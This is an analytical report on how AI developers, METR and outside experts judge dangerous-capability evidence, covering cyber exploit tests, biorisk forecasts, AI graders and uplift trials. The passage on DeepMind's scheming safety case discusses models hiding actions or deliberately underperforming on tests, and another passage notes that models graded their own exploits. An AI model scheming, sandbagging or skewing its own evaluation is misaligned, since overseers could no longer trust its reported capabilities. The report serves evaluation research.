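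Staff estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research overall. Anthropic's technical employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. These estimates could both be true. For example, if employees' own work takes up 60% of a project's duration and waiting for computers takes the other 40%, making the employees four times as fast would shorten the project to 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 4 = 0.55 of its former length, a speed-up of only 1.8×. METR also suspects that the employees' estimates were too high.

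### METR's second opinion

METR has also had trouble finding tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tried to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied more on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers than on its own testing. It interviewed an Anthropic employee from the team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR had ten working days to run three tests, with access to the model's visible reasoning.

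In the first test, a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the other two tests, which involved open-ended research and assessing conceptual arguments.

METR gave more weight to the weak results. It reasoned that feedback in real AI research is slower, more expensive and scarcer than in most tests, so researchers depend heavily on foresight and taste. A model that excels when it can constantly measure its progress may therefore be unable to run a research project that lasts several weeks. METR states this tentatively. If AI companies turn more of their research into tasks with quick, clear scores, the speed competition would predict research ability better than METR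 assumed.

The interviewed employee had a similar impression of the model's weaknesses. This is somewhat reassuring, though the employee and the people who wrote Anthropic's verdict presumably discuss the model with the same colleagues. METR (2026) disclosed that it was unpaid and that it drafted the published summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

The next assessment used much the same mix of evidence. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of the speed competition, the questionnaire and another interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. For a broader view, it directed readers to a separate study of research acceleration at Anthropic, for which it had received much more internal information.

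Mowshowitz (2026) does not accept Anthropic's position. He had accepted the September verdict as probably true, given how high Anthropic had set the threshold, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he headed his discussion of the November verdict "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the danger from automated research.

### Why a 98% score did not settle the cyber verdict

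In cybersecurity, Anthropic has to decide whether a model helps attackers who use known techniques (Tier 1) or conducts whole operations alone, inventing methods and adapting to keep its access (Tier 2). In February, Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem on Cybench, a standard benchmark, when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said that here too its existing tests could no longer track progress.

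The newer tests of Mythos 5.1 were much harder, and its results varied with how much help it received at the start.

| Test | What the model started with | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, with some browser defences absent | 245 of 250 attempts (98%) |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it | 222 of 410 attempts (54%) |
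| OSS-Fuzz | Fully patched open-source software and a place to begin testing it | 17 of roughly 830 targets (2%) |

An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into control over the program. Mythos 5 had succeeded in 88% of attempts on Firefox and Opus 5 in 52%, so the improvement was large. But the test did not require the models to find a flaw, and it ran without the sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in the next version of the browser. A real attacker would still have to escape the sandbox, reach a valuable system and stay hidden there.

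OSS-Fuzz is closer to the start of a real attack, because the model must find the flaw itself. Mythos 5.1 took complete control of more targets than Mythos 5 (13) or Opus 5 (4), but it was no better at finding flaws, which all three models did in about four-fifths of trials.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, saying that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 but that the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability." The system card's four cyber tests, including a large public benchmark called ExploitGym, measure whether a model can find flaws and build exploits. None requires it to keep its foothold while defenders try to remove it. Even perfect scores on all four would therefore not have shown that the model belonged in Tier 2, and the lack of observed Tier 2 behaviour is weak evidence that the model is incapable of it.

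Outside testing could have provided better evidence about Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute did not run these tests on Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Mythos 5.1 is more capable at hacking.

Mowshowitz did not believe the verdict. He thinks Mythos 5.1 probably belongs in Tier 2, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but considers the dispute largely moot because Anthropic gave the public version safeguards suited to the higher tier. With those safeguards, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. In his review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, he also objects to the company's decision to leave cyber out of its core threat models.

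Anthropic responded similarly when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the Tier 2 range on a test of online influence campaigns. It called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair. But Anthropic treated a low CoBench score as evidence that the model had not reached its AI research threshold, while it responded to high scores on the influence and internal research tests by looking for other evidence. This looks like another cut-off rule, in which low scores get far more weight than high ones.

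### Different thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds in different places, so their evaluators need different evidence. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Employees' reports of their own productivity would be fairly direct evidence for that, but much weaker evidence on Anthropic's question of whether a model could replace the researchers altogether. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is closer to Anthropic's, since its test is whether AI progress has roughly doubled in speed or a model could do the work of a whole research team at similar cost.

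The cyber thresholds differ even more. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Tests like OSS-Fuzz provide direct evidence of that ability, and Mythos 5.1 might well qualify even though it is in Anthropic's lower tier. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, so its evaluators have to estimate attackers' budgets as well as the model's skill. Two companies could reach opposite verdicts on equally capable models because their thresholds differ, even if they weigh the evidence in the same way.

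METR could help with such comparisons because it works with several developers. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to its *june 2026 progress report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that study examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, not whether they can automate research.

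### Judges who use the model

An Anthropic engineer who asks a model to fix a training run often finds out the same day whether the fix worked, while a biologist who rates a model's plan for a weapon will never find out whether it would have worked. This feedback should make employees better judges of what a model can do, since people in the lens-model studies were more accurate when they had a chance to learn. Exploit tests give even faster feedback, because the code either takes control of the program or fails.

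But this feedback covers only the first step. Engineers learn whether the model fixed the training run, but not whether thousands of such fixes are speeding up the company's research, let alone whether faster research will cause harm. Similarly, a working exploit doesn't show how a model would perform in a real cyber operation.

Unlike a hired virologist, employees also have a stake in the answer. They may favour a negative verdict because they want to keep using a model that makes their work easier, or because they resist the idea that it could replace them. Enthusiasm for the product could instead inflate their estimates of its usefulness. Nobody has measured how strong these biases are at any AI company.

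Models also help to produce the evidence about themselves. Anthropic's engineers used Opus 4.6 extensively, often under time pressure, to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.1 judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic considered the risk from Opus 4.6 small because it found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But if a model checks its own work, an accidental error could have the same effect as a deliberate one.

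Outsiders have fewer ways to catch such errors here than in biology. The virology test has a published average for human experts, and another laboratory could hire its own biologists to question a model. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun CoBench without the company's old code and messages, or spend a month working alongside its engineers. The cyber tests are more open, since ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public benchmarks, but outsiders would still need access to Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off to reproduce the results.

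## How different judges respond to the same evidence

Outsiders who can't rerun a company's tests can still review its argument and decide how much each result should count. Six reviewers did this with a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and published their findings in April 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim here was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

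Scheming is a different danger from weapons or hacking, but DeepMind's claim was still about what the model can do. The company and the reviewers also had access to the same published test results, so their disagreements partly reflect how each side weighed the evidence.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

DeepMind argued that a scheming model could not cause severe harm without a basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

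*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone. The team then checked its logic, worked out its own routes to harm and wrote three counter-arguments. Two of the six reviewers also weighed the test evidence. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

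The numerical version of that question is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

In this invented example, reviewers judge the claim that a model lacks the skill to hide its actions, given that it failed a stealth test. Suppose a model without the skill would fail 90% of the time, and a model with it would fail 30% of the time, either because the testers prompted it badly or because it underperformed on purpose. Failure is then 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 times as likely if the model lacks the skill. A reviewer who started with even odds on the claim multiplies them by 3 and ends at 3 to 1, or 75%.

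A second reviewer starts with the same even odds but thinks a skilled model would fail 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, so this reviewer ends at 60%. Running the test again wouldn't settle the matter, because the two reviewers disagree about how a skilled model would behave and have no model known to be skilled that they could test.

When there are several tests, reviewers also have to judge whether they are independent. If the model fails a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first reviewer's odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second test is nearly a copy of the first, a skilled model that failed one would fail the other for the same reasons, so the reviewer should stay close to 75%.

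Barrett and colleagues considered the probabilities highly subjective and the tests too interdependent to combine, so they reported verbal grades, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. More precise arithmetic would not have resolved the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles. They did not find the outputs directly useful, and they recommend the exercise only if time permits.

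The grades show how much a test's weight depends on the claim it is supposed to support. The reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation from the same results that the model lacks such stealth in actual use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. A panel may therefore have no single answer when asked how much weight it gives to stealth tests.

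The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. If one bad change can get past ordinary controls, a model might do great damage without much stealth, and its failures on stealth tests would be poor evidence of safety. The reviewers' other example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost more than $460 million, less than the $1 billion they had chosen as a mark of severe harm.

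The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter DeepMind's bias towards its own case. They also judged the document by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one. The weights they gave the evidence are therefore a useful check on DeepMind's, but not a neutral standard.

### Forecasts that depend on a virology test

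A more direct way to find a cue's weight is to ask the same person for a judgment with and without it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked how it would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

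| Assumption | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The virology test raised the median fivefold, and the safeguards removed most of the increase caused by the influenza scenario. The order of the middle two rows is strange, because the experts' median was slightly lower for half of non-experts being able to make a live virus than for a high score on a written test. The first is much closer to catastrophe. The small difference may be noise, but one would expect the live-virus median to be much higher.

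One explanation is that the experts took the test result as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they had thought in every respect. That may be a reasonable inference, since most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030 and were asked to assume that it happens by early 2026. The fivefold increase therefore probably overstates how much weight they gave the virology test itself.

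AI had already passed this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025. If the experts' conditional answers were accurate, their risk estimates should have risen to about 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panel was different and the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. It still suggests that people may react much less to an alarming test result than they said they would.

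The forecasters' estimates also differed from one another by far more than the median expert's estimate changed in response to the virology test. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or lower, while another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high. If a company appointed a few of these people as its evaluators, its risk estimate could depend more on whom it chose than on how well its model performed.

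Parry and colleagues also showed their forecasters a real result from a laboratory trial in which novices attempted biology tasks with or without AI. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

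Nearly half the forecasters did not change their estimates in response to a result that surprised most of them. This may be because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and someone who thinks accidents account for most of the risk has little reason to care what novices can do with AI. The nine who raised their estimates had also seen other people's forecasts and three more months of AI news, so they may not have been responding to the result.

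The same forecasters said that more worrying trial results would change their estimates. Their median risk estimate would be 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

Specialists and generalists also expected different results from the original trial. The median virologist predicted that 40% of the AI group would succeed, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The superforecasters were closer, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Lens-model research has similarly found that expertise makes no clear difference to accuracy.

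Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a model with six parameters to estimate harm from test results. They include how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many would be stopped and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He considers a case where a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. He estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the lower end equals his best estimate without AI.

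Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is close to his, though his figures may have influenced theirs. The steps are useful mainly because they show where evaluators disagree. An evaluator who thinks almost nobody wants to start an epidemic and one who thinks amateurs would always fail in the laboratory may both call the risk low, but only the second should change their mind after a successful trial.

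### From hacking puzzles to the odds of an attack

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would turn into harm. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, has tried to fill this gap by asking experts what benchmark results imply about real attacks.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts considered a criminal gang that had already got into a large company's systems and now needed working malware. Without AI, the gang's chance of success was 25%. The researchers showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty, measured by the time the fastest human team had needed. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success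 if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve.

Seven experts worked in two groups. They made individual estimates, discussed them within their group and then revised them. The averages below are for the five who gave final estimates for all of the first three puzzles.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
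| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve the benchmark's hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than these neat, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the most from an AI. The groups disagreed about how well the benchmark predicts real-world risk, which the lens model calls its cue validity.

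Group A's average dropped from the second puzzle to the third, although an AI that can solve a harder puzzle should be at least as useful to the gang. One expert explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than creative, and so less relevant to malware. The experts apparently responded to what each puzzle involved as well as to its difficulty, so a single benchmark score can contain more than one cue.

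Discussion moved people's answers closer to those of their own group. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A started at 40%, while two colleagues said 55% and 60%. After they talked, all three were between 55% and 60%. Members agreed within each group, but the two groups disagreed with each other, which a single group could not have shown. If an AI company convenes one panel and everyone agrees, it can't know whether a second panel would have agreed on a different answer.

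Overall, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved nearly all of Cybench when allowed repeated attempts. Whether the higher range now applies depends on what "can solve" means. Some experts in the pilot asked whether it meant solving a puzzle once or every time, and they answered on different assumptions. METR found a similar problem with the wording of Anthropic's staff survey.

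The pilot involved only seven experts, who had only 15 minutes per puzzle. Murray and colleagues excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimates each time.

A larger SaferAI study followed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each with the same basic structure:

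expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Nine of 43 invited experts agreed to work on a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for different parts of the attack and different levels of AI ability. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

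The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the growing disagreement also means that the experts disagreed most about the most capable models, which matter most for safety.

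Two experts on the panel responded to the evidence in ways that an average would have hidden. One gave the same estimate for a risk factor no matter how hard a task the AI could solve, which amounts to giving the benchmark a cue weight of zero. The other gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, and seems to have overlooked the baseline.

Experts' stated confidence was not a reliable sign of how far their estimates were from the group's average. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of their ranges with that distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so only some experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. This measures awareness of disagreement rather than accuracy, since an outlier can be right.

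Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Jakub Kryś, who worked on the project, has said that its main limitation is probably its reliance on only two benchmarks, and that experts sometimes objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the step in the attack they were judging. He also doubts that people can learn much from benchmark scores about the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and records of incidents.

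### Human raters and AI graders

Forecasting harm requires guesses about attackers and luck, so experts might agree more if they only had to rate how dangerous a model's answer is. There seems to be no published measurement of how closely specialists agree when they rate the same dangerous technical output. The three chemists who evaluated Mythos 5.1 gave it scores of 3, 3 and 0, but each worked on scenarios with the model and may have seen different answers, so the spread could come from the chemists or from the model. To separate the two, a company would need at least two specialists to rate each transcript without seeing each other's scores.

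Researchers have measured agreement between AI graders, but mostly on harmful content, such as abusive messages or poor responses to a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded the same 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.80 for whether a user was in crisis, 0.40 for the overall safety score and 0.24 for empathy.

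Much of the disagreement came from one lenient grader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the responses to crises as failures, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. Gemini also scored messages from its own model family about one point higher on a 0-to-5 scale than the other two graders did. Averaging the three graders' scores would reduce random errors but retain some of Gemini's leniency.

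The study is weak evidence of which grader was right. Its human standard was a single psychologist, who had helped design the scoring system and who rated 173 of the messages used in the comparison. Keeman and Keeman had also built a competing grader and trained it to match that psychologist's ratings. The disagreement between the AI models is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the psychologist.

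A second study, *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), deliberately varied the evidence that 13 AI judges received when classifying requests as safe or unsafe. It measured how often a verdict flipped when the judge received an explanation of an unfamiliar term, and how often it flipped when the definition of "unsafe" changed. These flip rates are close to cue weights because everything else in the case stays the same.

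On 194 English requests, explanations of new slang and recent events raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms made no consistent difference, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to the judges' performance.

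Changing the definition of safety affected the judges' verdicts much less than it should have. They were generally unlikely to change a verdict if the new definition or context conflicted with what they had learned in training. For example, a judge might keep approving questions about wine after a company tells it that company policy now forbids requests about alcohol.

AI graders may fail differently when they assess dangerous capabilities than when they assess harmful content. Developers train models extensively on what counts as harmful content, which probably gives them strong tendencies in how they judge it. Developers have less reason to train them on whether a laboratory plan would work. Some capability graders also compare an answer with a known solution, as in Anthropic's CoBench, which leaves less room for the grader's own tendencies to distort the grade. This risk is greater when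 a grader has to apply a rubric without a known solution. A developer could check for it by changing the rubric and seeing whether the grades change as they should.

The larger SaferAI study provides some evidence about how AI judges assess capability. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented expert personas and asked it for the same estimates that the human experts had made. Its probability estimates differed from theirs by less than 6% on average. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%, as was its estimate of total risk. The personas' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, perhaps because one model produced them all.

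The AI also sometimes reported less benefit to attackers from a model that could solve a harder task. This was inconsistent, because the prompt said that the model could solve all the easier tasks too. A company that replaced its human panel with these personas would get more agreement and a lower estimate of risk, but neither would show that its judgments had improved.

### What a low score can rule out

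Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers had not explained how their test scores supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 did well on the first of four reported biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain why it still judged the model to be below its threshold. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on biological weapons using six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and that Opus 4 might not be, but it mostly did not explain what its marks meant or which tests determined its conclusions.

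The companies published the evidence but not how likely they thought that evidence would be if the model were dangerous. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much a result should change their minds.

One reader who replied to the post asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended the companies' high standards because the tests did not require long memory or learning on the job, so a model could pass them and still be of little practical use. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic would then consider one of its two models dangerous and not the other. Stein-Perlman did not expect the test results to much influence safeguards or release decisions anyway.

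Anthropic now explains more, but its system card for Mythos 5.1 still gives no threshold for the weaknesses that decided the judgment on biological capabilities, so the main part of the criticism still applies.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models because they had not drawn out the models' best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with better prompting, tools or training.

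In Meta's run of a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, a score on an AI research test similarly rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow multiple attempts.

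Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the lower-bound idea into a formula. They place models and tests on a single scale of danger and take the most dangerous ability that the tests detect as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive along the relevant part of the scale, the chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold is

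chance of a miss = e^(−sensitivity × distance above the threshold)

For a model one unit above the threshold, tests with a sensitivity of 1 would miss the crossing 37% of the time. Tripling the sensitivity would cut this to 5%. The formula assumes that a model always fails tests beyond its true ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Real tests can also overestimate ability, as Anthropic suspected its DNA test did. Even a genuine pass shows only that the model can do the tested task, and the real task may be harder.

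Anthropic seemed to give low scores more weight than high ones with CoBench and its test of influence campaigns. If tests give only lower bounds, one might expect evaluators to give high scores more weight instead.

Likelihood ratios show when a low score deserves more weight than a high one. Suppose a test is easier than the dangerous task, so that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass it. A pass is then only 0.95 ÷ 0.60 = 1.6 times as likely from a dangerous model, while a failure is 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 times as likely from a harmless one. If poor prompting lowers the pass rates to 70% and 45%, a failure is only 0.55 ÷ 0.30 = 1.8 times as likely from a harmless model and loses most of its value as evidence of safety.

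Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only what attackers could get a model to do. A low score could be strong evidence if the evaluators were better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They might be better than amateurs, especially if they tested a version of the model without safety training. Outdoing a government with its own specialists would be much harder, and harder still if that government had stolen the model and could retrain it.

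## Whether the evidence predicts harm: controlled trials

Evaluators can test how much a model helps amateurs by running an uplift trial, in which only some of the participants get the model. The task is always a harmless substitute, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical. The results can still serve as a surrogate for harm, against which evaluators can compare benchmark scores and expert ratings.

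### How an uplift trial works

The participants in a trial stand in for a particular kind of attacker. Trials with novices are relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training, while trials with PhD biologists are more informative about groups that already have some expertise. Volunteers are imperfect substitutes either way, because they usually work fixed hours and an attacker might persist for years.

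The control group can normally use the internet, since an attacker without AI would have it too. Researchers must block the AI-written answers that search engines now show above their results. Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023, so its control groups work under conditions that few real attackers still face.

Researchers also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. The trial measures what the model can do if they are off, and comes closer to measuring risk if they are on.

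A controlled trial might score people on a set of questions, a written plan or real laboratory work. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, produce enough of the agent and release it. None of the trials below tested whether people could do all that.

### Novices at a computer

The trial closest to an ordinary benchmark comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

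AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large effect that multiplied accuracy by about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than its probability. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%.

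On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 0.28 with AI and 0.05 without it. Experts without AI averaged 0.22, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The 57 participants did different tasks, so each result rests on fewer people than the total. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and typically did one long computing task each. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

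AI did not help on one benchmark, a long virology task where novices scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. The researchers had given all participants the key published paper, which the models did not have. They suspect that this removed most of AI's benefit, because much of that benefit comes from finding the right source. A missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also made this result harder to interpret.

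The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.49, while novices using them scored 0.25. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with its help, even on the same kind of question.

Safeguards remained on, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. This conclusion applies to the models and filters of mid-2025. Some participants may also have had problems they did not mention.

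### Biologists writing a protocol

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists wrote a plan rather than answering questions. They had PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours, spread over up to three days, to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA.

Six used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safety training. Anthropic scored the procedures on a 96-point scale and counted how many of 18 critical failures each contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

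Procedures written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview procedures significantly better than the internet-only group's, although its written results give no interval for the difference. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but even the best single procedure had two critical failures.

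Mythos Preview also wrote five procedures by itself, with extra tools, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists who used it did no better than the model alone, much like the novices in the computer-based trial.

The scoring makes it hard to translate this uplift into harm. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a procedure, one with four fails just as surely as one with seven. The improvement matters only if the user finds and fixes the remaining errors, or if the next model stops making them. Uplift could rise for several model generations with little effect on harm, and then a small further improvement could increase harm greatly. A linear correlation would describe that pattern badly.

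In its other trial, Anthropic asked ten similar biologists to use Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but it had no control group working without the model. The graders estimated the uplift themselves and compared the plans with those from earlier models, so the result is closer to another expert rating than to a controlled measurement. Anthropic's tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1 also lacked a group without AI. It compared specialists with generalists, and both had AI help.

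### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

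The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

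The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval allows for AI having cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

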